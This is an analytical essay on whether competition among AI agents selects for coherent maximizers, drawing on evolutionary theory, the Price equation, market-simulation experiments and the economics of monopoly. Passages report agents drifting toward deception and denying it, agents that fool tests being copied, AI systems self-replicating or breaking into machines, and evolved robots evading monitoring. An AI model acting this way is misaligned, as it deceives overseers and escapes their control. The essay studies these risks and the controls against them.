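# Could regulation, agreement or a dominant actor suspend competitive selection on AI agents?

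## The argument that competition will turn AI agents into unified optimizers

Competitive selection occurs when a selector, such as a training process, a company, a market or a war, keeps, copies or funds some kinds of AI agent more than their rivals, so that those kinds become more common. Several writers on AI risk expect selection to influence advanced AI more than its designers will. One worry is that competition favours agents that pursue a single goal consistently and without limit, and that such agents end up with most of the power even if nobody meant to build them. One reply is that people could stop the competition, either because one company comes to own the field or because companies or governments agree to hold back. The strength of that reply depends on what competition would do to the agents, and how.

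### Unified goals and scattered ones

An AI agent is a program that takes actions to complete a task, rather than only answering questions. For example, an agent told to handle the week's groceries compares shops, places the order and disputes the bill if the eggs arrive broken.

A coherent maximizer is an agent that ranks outcomes consistently and makes every choice to reach the highest-ranked outcome it can. Suppose the grocery agent ranks outcomes only by money saved. It would buy the cheapest calories on sale and skip the birthday cake. Given the access, it would also cancel the newspaper and rent out the spare room, because those increase savings too. The forum post *Is strong coherence anti natural* gives a semi-formal definition, in which the system's decisions approximate choosing the action that maximizes the expected value of one fixed utility function, a rule that scores every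 state of the world.

A shard-like agent has many separate drives, each triggered by a particular kind of situation. A grocery agent of this kind shops the way most people do. It looks for bargains when it sees a price list, orders a cake when the calendar shows a birthday, and buys organic food when a message mentions the baby. Nothing in it determines how many dollars a cake is worth.

The word "shard" comes from shard theory, which Quintin Pope and Alex Turner proposed as an account of human values and which its followers extend to trained AI. According to the theory, training strengthens whichever internal computations led to a reward, so that they activate more readily in similar situations later. The system's values are the collection of these situation-dependent influences, not one overall goal copied from the reward. CHAI's *The Shard Theory of Human Values* (2022), a summary from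 a Berkeley research centre, uses the example of a friend's smile. The smile is rewarding, so the brain reinforces the thoughts that led to it, such as the thought of telling a joke, and those thoughts carry more weight afterwards. A forum encyclopedia entry by Udell and Noosphere89 describes the same mechanism in artificial networks.

The podcast AXRP (2023) introduced an interview with Pope by asking whether superhuman AI will look like "ruthless coherent utility optimization" or "a mishmash of contextually activated desires". Shard theory is a claim about what training produces, while the argument from competition is about what happens to the trained agents afterwards. A person could therefore accept shard theory and still expect maximizers to outcompete other agents.

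### Selection without biology

The evolutionary biologist Richard Lewontin reduced Darwin's theory to three conditions in *The Units of Selection* (1970). Individuals must differ (variation), offspring must resemble their parents in the traits that matter (heredity), and some variants must survive and reproduce at higher rates than others (differential propagation). Lewontin specified no mechanism of inheritance, so cultural transmission would satisfy the heredity condition as well as genes would.

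AI agents can meet all three conditions. They vary, because developers build them differently and users give them different instructions. They inherit traits, because developers make new agents by modifying old ones. Even when a company trains a model from scratch, it usually reuses earlier designs, data and training environments. And they propagate at different rates. *The Darwinian Argument for Worrying About AI*, a magazine essay by Hendrycks, the director of the Center for AI Safety, gives the example of social media recommendation algorithms. Platforms refine the ones that hold users' attention and discontinue the rest.

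Lewontin also pointed out that selection does not require scarcity. If two strains of bacteria grow in more broth than either needs, the strain that divides faster will still make up a growing share of the total. By the same reasoning, ending competition for customers would not stop selection among AI agents as long as people kept copying some agents faster than others.

*LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment on this. Each population had twenty agents that ran on the same language model and differed only in their system prompt, the standing instructions that come before each task. The agents answered one arithmetic problem per round for 25 rounds. Each began with 1,000 units of currency and earned 100 for any answer. In the accuracy market, a wrong answer cost 500. In the token market, wrong answers cost nothing, but agents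 paid one unit for every token (roughly, a fragment of a word) they wrote. When an agent went bankrupt, the experimenters replaced it with one whose prompt was a reworded copy of a prompt from one of the five most profitable survivors.

Over ten runs of each market, average accuracy rose from 37% to 94% in the accuracy market and fell from 37% to 10% in the token market. In eight of the ten token-market runs, every agent at the end descended from a single founder. The agents never learned the payment rule and received no feedback, so these changes did not come from strategy on their part. In a control where the experimenters removed agents at random, accuracy rose from 38% to 67%. That rise was not statistically significant, but rewording alone may tend to improve the prompts, in which case selection may not account for all of the rise to 94%. The fall to 10% is harder to attribute to rewording,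 because it went in the opposite direction.

So this kind of selection works quickly on present-day agents. Its direction depended entirely on what the market charged for. Accuracy fell in the token market because agents that write less also reason less, not because anyone was paying for wrong answers. A trait can spread because it is linked to another trait that selection favors. Coherence might spread this way without anyone wanting it, or it might decline. Pilgrim and colleagues measured accuracy and token use, and their results leave open which would happen.

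### The argument in steps

With those terms in hand, the argument is short.

1. AI agents differ in how consistently they pursue their goals.
2. An agent that pursues its goals more consistently wastes less, and so wins more money, customers, computing power or territory than its rivals.
3. Selectors copy the winners, and the copies inherit the winners' consistency.
4. This pressure persists, for long enough and with enough force for small advantages to add up.
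5. Therefore coherent maximizers come to make up most of the agents, or to hold most of the power, whatever their designers intended.

The claim that agents differ is easy to accept, and the claim about copying has at least a laboratory precedent. The step from consistency to maximizing has a small gap, since an agent that wants a tidy house and stops when the house is tidy is consistent. To close the gap, one must also assume that agents grow more slowly if they stop once their goals are met, which is plausible in a race for market share but less so elsewhere. Most of the philosophical debate, though, has been about the claim that inconsistency puts an agent at a disadvantage.

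### What inconsistency costs

The standard illustration is the money pump. Gustafsson's *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022) opens with a version in which a candidate has an offer of a full professorship at $5,000 a year. The candidate prefers an assistant professorship at $6,000 to this offer because the pay is so much better, an associate professorship at $5,500 to the assistant professorship because it has more prestige, and the full professorship at $5,000 to the associate professorship for the same reason, so the preferences form a cycle. A corrupt dean charges $20 for each swap. After three swaps, the candidate has the original offer back and is $60 poorer, and the dean can start the cycle again.

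Gustafsson concedes that a candidate who foresaw all three offers would refuse the second swap. But the dean can instead ask for $20 at the start to let the candidate keep the full professorship. If the candidate refuses to pay, the dean will offer the associate post, and if the candidate refuses that too, a choice between the assistant post and the full professorship. The candidate reasons backwards from the last offer. They would choose the assistant post there, so the middle offer is effectively a choice between the associate and assistant posts, and they would choose the associate post. The opening choice is therefore between the associate post and the full professorship minus $20. The candidate prefers the latter, so they pay $20 to keep a post they already had.

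In *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, Grace (2021) describes an assistant bot that buys its owner a gym membership at $5 a week, upgrades to $7 to add morning classes, then accepts $1 off for using the gym only in the evenings. The owner now pays $6 a week for a membership that includes morning classes they can't attend. Grace was answering Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, who had pointed out that any behaviour maximizes some utility function. Even a creature twitching on the ground may want those twitches in that order. Grace replies that the bot has actual motives inside it, and that by those motives it is wasting money. That gives the bot a reason to reform itself, gives its makers a reason to fix it, and gives better-organized rivals an advantage. Only the last of these is competition among agents, so some of the pressure toward coherence could remain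 even if companies stopped competing entirely.

Grace acknowledges not knowing how strong the pressure is. Humans are still inconsistent after hundreds of thousands of years of biological and cultural evolution, which suggests that the pressure is weak, though engineers sometimes quickly achieve things that evolution took a long time to achieve or never did.

Thornley's *There are no coherence theorems* (2023) raises a deeper objection. An agent that maximizes expected utility must have complete preferences, meaning that for any two options it either prefers one or is exactly indifferent. Thornley imagines someone who has no preference between a Fabergé egg and a long-lost wedding album, and still has none when a dollar is added to the egg. If this person were indifferent, the extra dollar would make them prefer the egg, so their preferences must be incomplete. An agent with incomplete preferences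 has no single scale on which to score every option. A money pump could exploit such an agent by leading it to trade the egg for the album and then the album for a slightly worse egg. But the agent can avoid this loss, without becoming an expected utility maximizer, by never choosing anything it likes less than an option it has already turned down. Gustafsson's arguments for the other requirements of expected utility theory assume completeness, so on Thornley's account they do not apply to such an agent either.

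A reply posted beneath *There are no coherence theorems* called completeness reasonable and challenged Thornley to describe a powerful, economically useful system that lacks it and does not look foolish. That is a fair challenge. Thornley's proof that the policy never makes the agent act against its own preferences also assumes that the agent knows which trades are coming. When it doesn't, he attributes any loss to its ignorance rather than its preferences. Philosophers can draw that distinction, but a market removes ill-informed agents as well as irrational ones.

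Still, the objection seriously weakens the argument as a prediction. Competition may well eliminate agents with circular preferences, at least where somebody is around to exploit them, but it is much less clear why it would eliminate agents with gaps in their preferences. An agent with many gaps and no circular preferences could survive hard competition while looking, from the outside, more like the shard-like shopper than the single-minded one.

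### Hendrycks on firms, armies and selfishness

Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, makes the fullest case that competition will shape AI for the worse. He argues that competition pushes companies to hand AI more and more decisions, because it is cheap and usually right, and to drop oversight to save time. Companies that hold out fall behind. Some will loosen the rules they give their agents, replacing "don't break the law" with "don't get caught breaking the law". An agent with looser rules has more options, so over many cases it does better. The pressure is stronger in war. Hendrycks imagines commanders who see a 10% chance of losing control of their AI systems if they grant them more autonomy, and certain defeat if they refuse while the enemy goes ahead. Rational commanders might accept the risk of losing control.

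On this view, it doesn't matter that people choose the agents, because a manager who picks the most competitive one is responding to competitive pressure. Hendrycks therefore drops the distinction between natural and artificial selection. Critics dispute this, arguing that people breed AI more like the way they breed dogs.

However, Hendrycks expects mostly selfishness and power-seeking to spread, and neither is the same as coherence. Selfishness here means behaviour that spreads an agent's own information at others' expense, with or without intent. Hendrycks's example is the lancet liver fluke, a parasite that drives an ant up a blade of grass so that a grazing animal will eat it. Nobody would say the fluke has a consistent ranking of outcomes. Power-seeking is the pursuit of influence and resources, and Hendrycks notes that selfish agents sometimes do better by giving power up, for instance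 to offspring. A coherent maximizer could also be wholly unselfish, like a grocery agent that cared only about the household's welfare and uninstalled itself when a better product came out.

Hendrycks comes nearest to the coherence argument in a passage on "fitness maximizers", AIs that can edit their own values and that drop every goal except their own propagation because any other goal is a handicap. Yet the appendix rejects the familiar picture of a fanatical optimizer, arguing that an AI obsessed with paperclips would fare badly among rivals without such an obsession. The two passages are compatible, since propagation is the one goal an agent can pursue well without being selected against. But together they leave little room for competition to produce a unified optimizer except through AIs that modify themselves.

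The experimental evidence also gives more support to the claim that competition encourages vices such as deceit than to the claim that it makes agents unified. *Evolving Deception* (2026) reports on language-model agents that bid against each other for work and revised their own strategies. They drifted toward deception even where honest strategies stayed viable, and under sustained pressure some came to deny their own dishonesty. That fits Hendrycks's forecast about deceit, but it does not suggest that the agents were internally consistent.

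Competition may not even make AI agents selfish. *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (2026) models alignment as a service to humans that reduces an AI's number of copies by c but earns it a reward, B. A coefficient, r, measures how strongly human rewards favour aligned behaviour over self-directed behaviour. If humans reward both equally, r is zero and alignment only reduces the AI's copies. If rB exceeds c, selection favours alignment even in ordinary times. The outcome therefore depends largely on whether people can distinguish aligned from self-directed behaviour and still have something to offer AIs. Hendrycks doubts both for advanced AI.

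These forecasts about deceit, power or coherence all assume that competitive pressure persists. If the competition were brief, shard-like agents would stay much as training made them. Hendrycks grants that "unprecedented global and economic coordination" could thwart selection, and ends by urging companies and nations to "extinguish competitive pressures". His paper opens with a happy story in which one well-meaning laboratory supplies nearly everyone's AI, which it then calls highly improbable. Besides such a monopoly, the proposed ways of ending the pressure are a pact among the leading companies, a treaty between states, licensing that forbids the most dangerous ways of competing, and a single system or authority above all the rest. Nick Bostrom has argued that only the last of these could bring evolution under control.

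## What it would take to stop selection

Selection on AI agents is suspended when differences between the agents no longer affect which of them spread, whether temporarily or permanently. For example, a company that runs a hundred grocery agents would normally copy the ones that save customers the most money and retire the ones that save the least. If it instead picked ten agents to retire and ten others to copy at random each month, the agents would still differ, and some would still spread while others disappeared, but their differences would not affect which ones did.

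Monopolies, pacts and treaties don't pick agents by lottery, and they may not fully suspend selection. Competition may slow down or start to reward a different trait. It may stop at one level, such as the market, and continue at another. A new selector may also replace the old one. In all of these cases, agents' traits still influence which agents spread.

Selection can also be suspended on one trait at a time. If a company copied its most accurate agents, and coherent agents were no more accurate than shard-like ones, the company would be selecting on accuracy but not on coherence. That would be enough to block the argument about maximizers. It would be hard to arrange, though, because traits are correlated, as brevity and inaccuracy were in the token market of Pilgrim and colleagues.

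### The Price equation

George Price, a chemist and science journalist who later turned to evolutionary theory, found a way to separate selection from every other cause of change in a population. Gardner (2020), in *Price's equation made clear*, writes it in a form equivalent to this:

Δz̄ = Cov(w, z) + E(w Δz)

The letter z stands for any numerical trait. Here, z is 1 for a coherent maximizer and 0 for a shard-like agent. The bar means an average, so z̄ is the maximizers' share of the population, and Δz̄ is the change in that share from one round of copying to the next. An agent's fitness, w, is the factor by which its line's share of the population changes in a round. Fitness averages 1 across the population, so an agent with a w of 2 doubles its line's share.

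The selection term, Cov(w, z), is the covariance of fitness w and the trait z. It equals the average of the product wz minus the product of the averages of w and z. It is positive when agents with more of the trait tend to spread more.

In the last term, Δz is the difference between an agent and its copies, and E is the average over all agents. Multiplying by w gives more weight to agents that leave more copies. This term, transmission, covers every change between an original and its copies, such as errors, retraining or deliberate redesign.

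The equation follows from the definitions of its terms, so it can't predict anything by itself. Gardner reports that critics have compared it to saying that a football team wins by scoring more goals than its opponent, and replies that a child learning the game needs to know that. This section needs a general definition of selection, which the equation provides. Selection on a trait has stopped when Cov(w, z) is zero.

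A lottery can favor one kind of agent by chance. If the grocery company's lots fell mostly on shard-like agents one month, maximizers would gain ground and the covariance for that month would be positive. Gardner removes luck by using each agent's expected fitness, which is its average fitness over all the ways the round could have gone. The changes that luck still produces are a form of drift.

Price also showed that the covariance equals the variance of the trait multiplied by the slope of the best-fit line of fitness against the trait, so it is zero if either is zero. A lottery makes the slope zero, and so does a freeze in which nobody copies or retires any agent. Making every agent identical removes the variance, but only until somebody modifies one.

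None of these measures affects the transmission term, which can transform a population without any selection. Suppose all agents have equal fitness, but routine updates turn 1% of the shard-like agents into maximizers each round. Maximizers would go from 10% of the population to 90% in about 220 rounds.

### Slower selection and redirected selection

Now suppose that copies are exact and that, in each round, maximizers leave 105 copies for every 100 left by the same number of shard-like agents. If maximizers start at 10% of the population, their ratio to shard-like agents is 1 to 9, and it grows by 5% each round. When they reach 90%, the ratio is 9 to 1, which is 81 times higher. This takes about 90 rounds, because 1.05⁹⁰ is about 81.

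The maximizers' share rises slowly at first, from 10% to 10.45% in the opening round. At the halfway point it is rising by about 1.2 percentage points a round. With an advantage of 1%, the same calculation gives about 440 rounds, and with 0.1% about 4,400. If a round lasts a month, cutting the advantage from 5% to 1% lengthens the process from seven and a half years to nearly 37. The extra time could be very useful, but maximizers would still take over unless people used it to change the terms of the competition.

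The date also depends on how common the best-adapted type is at the start. Lo and Zhao (2026) prove in *Adapting the Process of Adaptation* that adaptation by natural selection alone can take arbitrarily long when that type is initially rare. In the example, a type that began as one agent in a million would need about 330 rounds to reach 90% of the population, even with the 5% advantage.

Slowing selection usually only delays the outcome, but it can change the outcome when copying is imperfect. Frank (2011) analyses the balance between selection and imperfect copying in *Natural selection. III. Selection versus transmission and the levels of selection*. In the simplest case, a harmful mutation settles at a frequency of μ/s, where μ is the rate at which copying creates it and s is the disadvantage it carries. Suppose that 2% of the maximizers' copies come out shard-like. With a 5% advantage,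 maximizers would level off at about 58% of the population. With a 1% advantage, they would die out, because each round of copying would lose more of them than selection added.

So weakening the competition could be enough if copying tended to make agents less coherent. But computers copy files almost perfectly, so losses that large would have to come from retraining and rewriting, which might just as easily make agents more coherent.

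Changing the direction of selection is different from stopping it. If customers paid more for agents that stop when the job is done, the covariance would turn negative, and a 5% advantage for shard-like agents would take maximizers from 90% back to 10% in the same 90 rounds. Penalties for copying dangerous agents would aim for a similar reversal. Reversing selection has the advantage of changing the mix of agents, which suspending it would leave as it was. But this works only while selection continues, and selection favours any agent that passes the test, even if it is dangerous.

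Lo and Zhao model agents that generate variants of themselves, test them and keep the best. If the test has the wrong target, the agents' measured performance keeps improving while they converge on the wrong behaviour, and generating more variants makes them converge faster. In the model, natural selection acting on real outcomes can eventually correct this error, though perhaps slowly. A regulator that redirected selection with a bad test and shut out all other competition would lose that correction. However, the correction in the model favours whatever reproduces best, which people may not want either.

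### The levels at which selection acts

Selection acts on AI agents at several levels. In training, an optimization procedure strengthens some internal computations and weakens others, and engineers keep the best of many attempts. The company that built the agents then chooses which to release. Customers choose which ones to use, and their money pays for successors. Above the companies, rival states decide which laboratories to fund and which systems to give their armies.

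Selection at these levels can favor different traits. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry, two evolutionary biologists and an AI researcher, argue in *Evolvable AI* (April 2026) that a company may select for docility while the platforms that use its agents select for engagement or for evading filters. Adversaries may select for offensive capability. Selection at the later stages can bring back traits that the company had bred out.

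Suppose every AI company signs a pact that fixes its market share, so customers' choice between companies no longer matters. Inside each company, engineers still copy the agents that finish the most tasks. If maximizers have a 5% advantage there, their share rises from 10% to 10.45% in the first round, the same as without the pact.

Frank shows how to account for this with the Price equation. If each company counts as one unit, the covariance between companies is zero and the whole change appears in the transmission term, because each company's next generation differs from its last. Selection inside a group looks like biased transmission when viewed from the level above. An observer who watched only the market would conclude that selection had stopped, and would be unable to explain why agents were still becoming more coherent.

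How often selection happens at each level also matters. Frank points out that when groups can't grow without limit, the more rounds of selection there are within groups for each round between them, the more selection within groups dominates. AI companies can test many variants between releases, and wars are rarer than releases. A treaty that ended military rivalry could therefore leave the fastest rounds of selection in place.

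The Darwin Gödel Machine, an experimental system in which coding agents modify their own code, shows that selection at the inner levels can happen without a market. The system tests each new version and keeps the successful ones as parents for later versions. According to Boudry's *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, two sets of programming problems chosen by people largely determine which agents become parents. Customers play no part, so a company with no competitors could run such a system indefinitely.

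Stopping selection within a group doesn't stop selection between groups. Bodies suppress competition among their own cells but still compete with other bodies. Similarly, a state could nationalise its AI industry and end all rivalry within it, but still choose its agents for their performance against another state's. *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* identifies conditions under which selection favours alignment, but its model leaves out the organizations that develop and deploy AI, and real selection may act through them. Its results would therefore not show whether stopping selection at one level is enough.

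Ending competition at one level could still help if most of the pressure toward coherence came from that level, but nobody has measured how much each level contributes. Some of the pressure probably comes from training itself, and the only way to suspend selection in training is to stop training.

### Breeders and ecosystems

Müller, Steels and Szathmáry distinguish two settings in which AI could evolve. In a breeder setting, people set the criteria and control which systems reproduce. In an ecosystem setting, selection arises from an open environment and human control erodes. A standard example of an ecosystem setting is Tierra, a simulation in which small programs copy themselves and compete for memory and processor time. Parasites emerged there, followed by parasites of those parasites, though nobody had intended either. Tierra was safely contained in a sandbox, but the worry is that AI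 agents able to copy themselves across the internet would not be.

They propose restricting replication, treating variants of a model as genetic material, and reshaping selection so that it works against deception. Above all, they want centralized human control of AI reproduction that is "absolute and complete", according to *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*, an announcement from Szathmáry's institute, the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research. Weaker control would select for agents that can evade it, as antibiotics select for resistant bacteria.

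Suppose that each uncontrolled agent runs for one round and attempts twenty copies, and that the authorities block 99% of them. Each agent then leaves 0.2 copies on average, and the population soon dies out. But a variant that gets 10% of its copies through leaves two copies a round, so its numbers double each round while the controls remove its competitors. Incomplete control can therefore succeed as long as every variant leaves fewer than one copy on average. People eradicated smallpox without preventing every infection, but agents may be harder to control because a capable agent, unlike a virus, might study the controls.

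Eiben, Ellers and colleagues (2021), in *Robot Evolution*, suggested controlling evolving robots centrally by letting them reproduce only in one or a few centres, where staff could count them, cap the number built each day, test the new robots and use a "kill switch" to halt the whole process. They warned that robots might evolve ways around this, for instance by no longer sharing the data that allow people to monitor them. Central control would have to cover a great many computers if it were applied to AI agents, because an agent can reproduce without a factory, using only a suitable computer and a copy of its files.

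Complete control over AI agents would replace many selectors with one, which would not in itself suspend selection. The controller could choose which agents to copy at random, but would more plausibly copy those that did best on its own tests. If those tests rewarded single-minded pursuit of a goal, maximizers would spread even under perfect control. The controller could, however, choose the selection criteria or stop selecting altogether.

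### Whether breeding is safe

Boudry and Friederich are less worried about human selectors in *The Selfish Machine?* (2025). They accept that AI development meets Lewontin's three conditions, but call these a minimal definition. Following the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith, they hold that evolution can be more or less Darwinian along several dimensions, such as how faithfully traits are passed on and how far success depends on an individual's own features. AI development is far from the typical Darwinian case because developers borrow improvements from unrelated systems, redesign in large leaps and foresee some of the effects of their changes. Much of that work falls under the transmission term of the Price equation.

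Boudry and Friederich compare selection on AI to domestication. In an essay for HumanProgress, Boudry explains that an animal is domesticated when people control its reproduction. Dog breeders select ruthlessly against attacks on people, so a dog that bites its owner is seldom bred. Companies can likewise compete fiercely to sell docile AI, in which case competition favours docility. The argument depends on people keeping control of reproduction, and Boudry and Friederich agree that AIs reproducing without human supervision, like feral animals, could be a grave danger.

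One of Müller, Steels and Szathmáry's two main objections is that the comparison with breeding presumes central control. Anyone can copy and modify a model whose weights are public, and hobbyists, competitors and users all influence which versions spread. To them this looks more like ecology than husbandry. Boudry replies that selection by many people is still breeding. Thousands of farmers and dog owners with different tastes produced the old crop varieties and breeds, and such differences in taste make it less likely that one type of AI will take over everywhere.

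If varied selectors preserve varied agents, a single selector with a single set of tests might produce more uniform ones, which is a problem for anyone who hopes that a monopoly or a central authority would keep maximizers from spreading. Variety among selectors offers less protection when they share a preference. Dog owners want different things from a dog, including different sizes, but nearly everyone who buys an AI agent wants it to finish the task. If coherence helps with that, thousands of independent buyers would all select for it.

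The second objection was that developers select AI for intelligence, which affects people's ability to control it, whereas breeders select animals for traits such as fur or milk, which don't. Boudry answers that chess programs have surpassed every grandmaster without becoming harder to control. But intelligence matters more in an agent that writes software and rents servers, because it can affect its own copying, while a chess program can only choose moves.

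Boudry sent a condensed version of these arguments to the journal that had published *Evolvable AI*, and Müller, Steels and Szathmáry, who wrote that paper, replied in July. In *Reply to Boudry* (2026), they argue that breeders of complex AI will have to judge it by its outward behaviour, which makes rare catastrophic failures hard to find in testing. They add that an AI can gain leverage over people by deceiving them, and cite experiments in which AI systems copied themselves without explicit instructions or broke into other machines to do so. They say these abilities didn't come from evolution but could make an ecosystem setting possible. Because so much is at stake, they want regulation before the danger is obvious.

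Boudry, in *What Does AI Want?*, points out that dog breeders also judged by outward behaviour for thousands of years, without knowing any genetics. That is true, but a flaw in a popular model is present in every copy from the first day, not just in one animal and its descendants. He also denies that language models deceive in the biological sense, because a deployed model's future spread doesn't depend on whether it fools anyone. This is hard to accept for agents that companies keep or discard based on test results, since an agent that fools the test gets copied. His earlier point that companies retrain models when they catch them deceiving is more persuasive, though it covers only the deception they catch.

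The two sides are closer than the exchange suggests. Both would ban the release of self-replicating agents, and Boudry expects some AIs to go feral eventually, by accident or through malice. They disagree mainly about how soon that will happen. Boudry's essay also describes house cats as only partly domesticated, since most roam, and the same may be true of models with public weights.

It would help to be able to tell which setting a given system is in. Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, propose that regulators check five properties:

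- whether the system can create new instances of itself
- whether its prompts, memories or code persist in later versions
- whether it has some means of varying them
- whether rewards, benchmarks or markets favour some variants
- whether it has access to browsers, cloud computers or other outside resources

They would also require developers to keep lineage records, so that an auditor could trace where an agent's instructions and tools came from. These records would help auditors check a claim that selection had been suspended, by showing which agents had left copies and how those copies differed from the originals.

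### A population with selection switched off

Pilgrim and colleagues came close to suspending selection in the control they ran alongside their two markets. This neutral condition had no payments, costs or bankruptcies. Each round, they removed two agents at random and replaced each with a new one, whose prompt was a reworded copy of a prompt drawn at random from the population. The process worked like the grocery company's lottery, except that the copies were inexact.

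| Condition | Accuracy, first to last round | Tokens per answer, first to last round | Founders with surviving descendants | Largest family's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy market | 37% to 94% | 312 to 443 | 5.1 of 20 | 47% |
| Token market | 37% to 10% | 309 to 160 | 1.3 of 20 | 93% |
| Neutral | 38% to 67% | 310 to 383 | 6.7 of 20 | 32% |

Drift changed the population even though nothing favoured any agent in the neutral condition. On average over the ten runs, about two thirds of the founding lines died out within 25 rounds, and the largest line ended with about a third of the population. Suspending selection would therefore not preserve the mixture of agents that existed when the suspension began, at least in a population this small.

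With selection off, the rise in accuracy must have come from luck or from the rewording. Luck alone would produce a result this extreme 3.9% of the time, which would pass the usual 5% threshold. But Pilgrim and colleagues ran twelve tests, and correcting for that raised the figure to 11.7%, so both explanations remain possible.

The rewording could plausibly have been biased. The same language model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, both answered the questions and reworded the prompts. Its rewording instructions did not mention accuracy, but it was free to add sentences and constraints, and the neutral agents tended to write longer answers in later rounds. Across all three conditions, agents that wrote more were right more often, with a correlation of 0.82.

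Rewording did not necessarily cause half of the rise in the accuracy market, even though the neutral rise was about half as large. The accuracy market replaced only 0.74 agents per round on average, compared with two in the neutral condition, so rewording had fewer chances to affect the results. Selection clearly had an effect in both markets, since final accuracy was significantly higher in the accuracy market than in the neutral condition and significantly lower in the token market. The survivors' prompts also suggest this. Those in the accuracy market had instructions such as "Double-check your calculations", while one in the token market began "You are a silent calculator".

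The experiment tested only one model, on arithmetic, and the experimenters chose some of the settings after a pilot run. More runs of the neutral condition would settle whether the rewording was biased. Such a bias would matter because AI companies increasingly use AI to write the prompts, code and training material for later AI systems. Even with selection completely suspended, agents could become more coherent if the model doing the rewriting tends to tidy up conflicting instructions, or more shard-like if it tends to add exceptions for special cases.

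Agents that learn could change even faster. Lo and Zhao compare natural selection with a process in which agents also pass on what they have learned, and with another in which they also search among variants of themselves. When learning works well enough, a population adapts faster with inherited learning than through selection alone, and faster again when self-directed search is added. Inherited learning doesn't require any agent to outcompete another, so it would continue under a lottery. In self-directed search, selection happens inside the agent, so a pact between companies would not apply to it unless the pact also covered the changes agents may make to themselves.

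## Whether a monopoly company would escape competitive pressure

A company with no rivals can sell agents that are less single-minded than they could be. Suppose one company supplies every household's grocery agent. The agent buys the birthday cake, asks before it cancels the newspaper and stops shopping when the cupboards are full. A more single-minded agent would save each household another $10 a week, but nobody sells one. If a rival did, some customers would switch, and the company would have to make its own agent more single-minded or lose sales.

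A monopoly would therefore remove one source of selection, customers who can switch to a competitor. Economists have long disagreed about whether monopolies make less effort, and about who benefits when they do. Their evidence is about people rather than AI agents, but people would presumably run the monopoly, at least at first.

### What markets select for

Alchian (1950), in *Uncertainty, Evolution, and Economic Theory*, argued that a market could fill up with firms that seem to have made sensible decisions even if nobody in it reasoned well. If thousands of travellers leave Chicago on roads picked at random, and only one road has petrol stations, soon only the travellers on that road will still be driving. An observer might credit them with foresight. Similarly, firms that lose money disappear and firms that make money survive, whatever the reasoning behind their decisions.

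Milton Friedman used the same idea in 1953 to defend treating firms as if they maximized profit, arguing that natural selection among firms "helps to validate" the assumption (quoted in Blume and Easley, 2007, *Market Competition and Selection*). His argument resembles the one that competition among agents will produce coherent maximizers. But Alchian had made the weaker claim that a firm needs only positive profits to survive, not maximum ones, and earns them by being better than its actual competitors. He wrote that the award in a race goes to the relatively fastest "even if all the competitors loaf".

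By Alchian's criterion, a monopolist survives as long as its revenue covers its costs. With no competitors, it can spend the rest of its potential profit on something else, such as gentler agents. Stephen Enke argued in 1951 that competition would eventually leave only firms close to the optimum, but he limited the claim to firms in active competition and excluded "isolated monopolies".

Later theorists found problems with Friedman's claim even where competition is fierce. Blume and Easley describe a model by Dutta and Radner in which a firm's owners decide how much of its earnings to take as dividends and how much to keep in reserve. Owners who maximize the expected value of their dividends never let the reserve grow beyond a certain size, so a long enough run of losses will bankrupt the firm. If the owners hold back more, the firm is more likely to survive. A market can therefore remove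 firms that maximize expected profit while more cautious firms survive. It might also remove AI agents that pursued their goals without keeping anything in reserve, though this objection wouldn't apply to an agent that maximized its own survival.

### Slack and its critics

John Hicks wrote in 1935 that "the best of all monopoly profits is a quiet life." Leibenstein's *Allocative Efficiency* (1966) developed the thought into a theory of X-inefficiency, the output that firms lose because their people work less hard and look for improvements less thoroughly than they could. He argued that where competitive pressure is light, many people will give up some efficiency for an easier time and better relations with their colleagues.

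Much of Leibenstein's evidence came from missions that the International Labour Organization sent to factories in Asia. The missions often cut labour costs per unit by more than a quarter, without new capital, by rearranging machinery, controlling waste or changing work methods. When they returned to some of the firms a year or more later, the managers had gone back to the old methods. Leibenstein conceded that these firms might not be typical. Many of them probably also had competitors, so the missions' results are better evidence that slack exists than that monopoly causes it.

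The article set off what Perelman (2011), in *Retrospectives*, calls a firestorm, because Leibenstein was attacking the assumption that firms minimize their costs, which underlies much of price theory. The Chicago economist George Stigler was among the fiercest critics. A good test of that assumption would be an industry that went from no outside competition to a great deal of it, for reasons it did not control.

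### Iron ore before and after Brazil

The iron mines around the Great Lakes came close to providing that test. For nearly a century they had no outside competition for the region's steelmakers, because of the cost of shipping ore into the Great Lakes. But the mines were not one firm, since Minnesota alone had eight producing iron pellets in 1980.

Schmitz (2005), in *What Determines Productivity?*, works out how much protection this gave them. A Brazilian producer already selling to Europe would gain by switching to Chicago only if the Chicago price exceeded a ceiling:

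ceiling = European price + (freight to Chicago − freight to Europe)

Canadian government estimates for 1994 put the European price at $38.03, the freight to Chicago at $24.35 and the freight to Europe at $6.50. The ceiling was therefore $55.88, 47% above the European price. While local prices stayed below that, the mines could be wasteful without attracting Brazilian ore.

In the early 1980s steel production around the Atlantic slumped and the price of ore in Europe fell, which lowered the ceiling on what local mines could charge in Chicago. Brazilian pellets delivered there would have cost over 20% more than local ones in the late 1970s, but over 20% less within a few years. Labour productivity in Minnesota's pellet mines had shown little trend during the 1970s, but it more than doubled between 1980 and 1987. It also doubled in Canada, where output per unit of materials rose by nearly 60%.

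Most of the improvement came from changes in work rules. Before the crisis, machine operators could not make simple repairs to their own machines. Repair workers belonged to nearly 30 job classes, and a worker in one class could not do another class's jobs. Machines stood idle until the right person arrived, while furnaces elsewhere in the plant kept burning fuel. After miners and managers loosened the rules, repair staff at Minnesota's largest mine fell from about half of the workforce to a quarter. Total employment there halved, yet output returned to its earlier level.

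Very little of this was selection in the sense of the Price equation. In Schmitz's breakdown of Minnesota's gain from 1980 to 1987, 77% came from improvement within mines, 14% from the most improved mines increasing their share of hours worked, 3% from hours moving toward mines that were already more productive, and 6% from closures. Only the last two, 9% of the total, belong in the selection term. The other 91% is transmission, because it depended on the same mines changing how they worked.

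The mines had operated with slack for decades, but much of it disappeared within seven years, mostly because of the threat of replacement, even though hardly any replacement took place. An AI monopolist might respond in the same way, making its agents more relentless as soon as a serious entrant appeared and before losing any customers.

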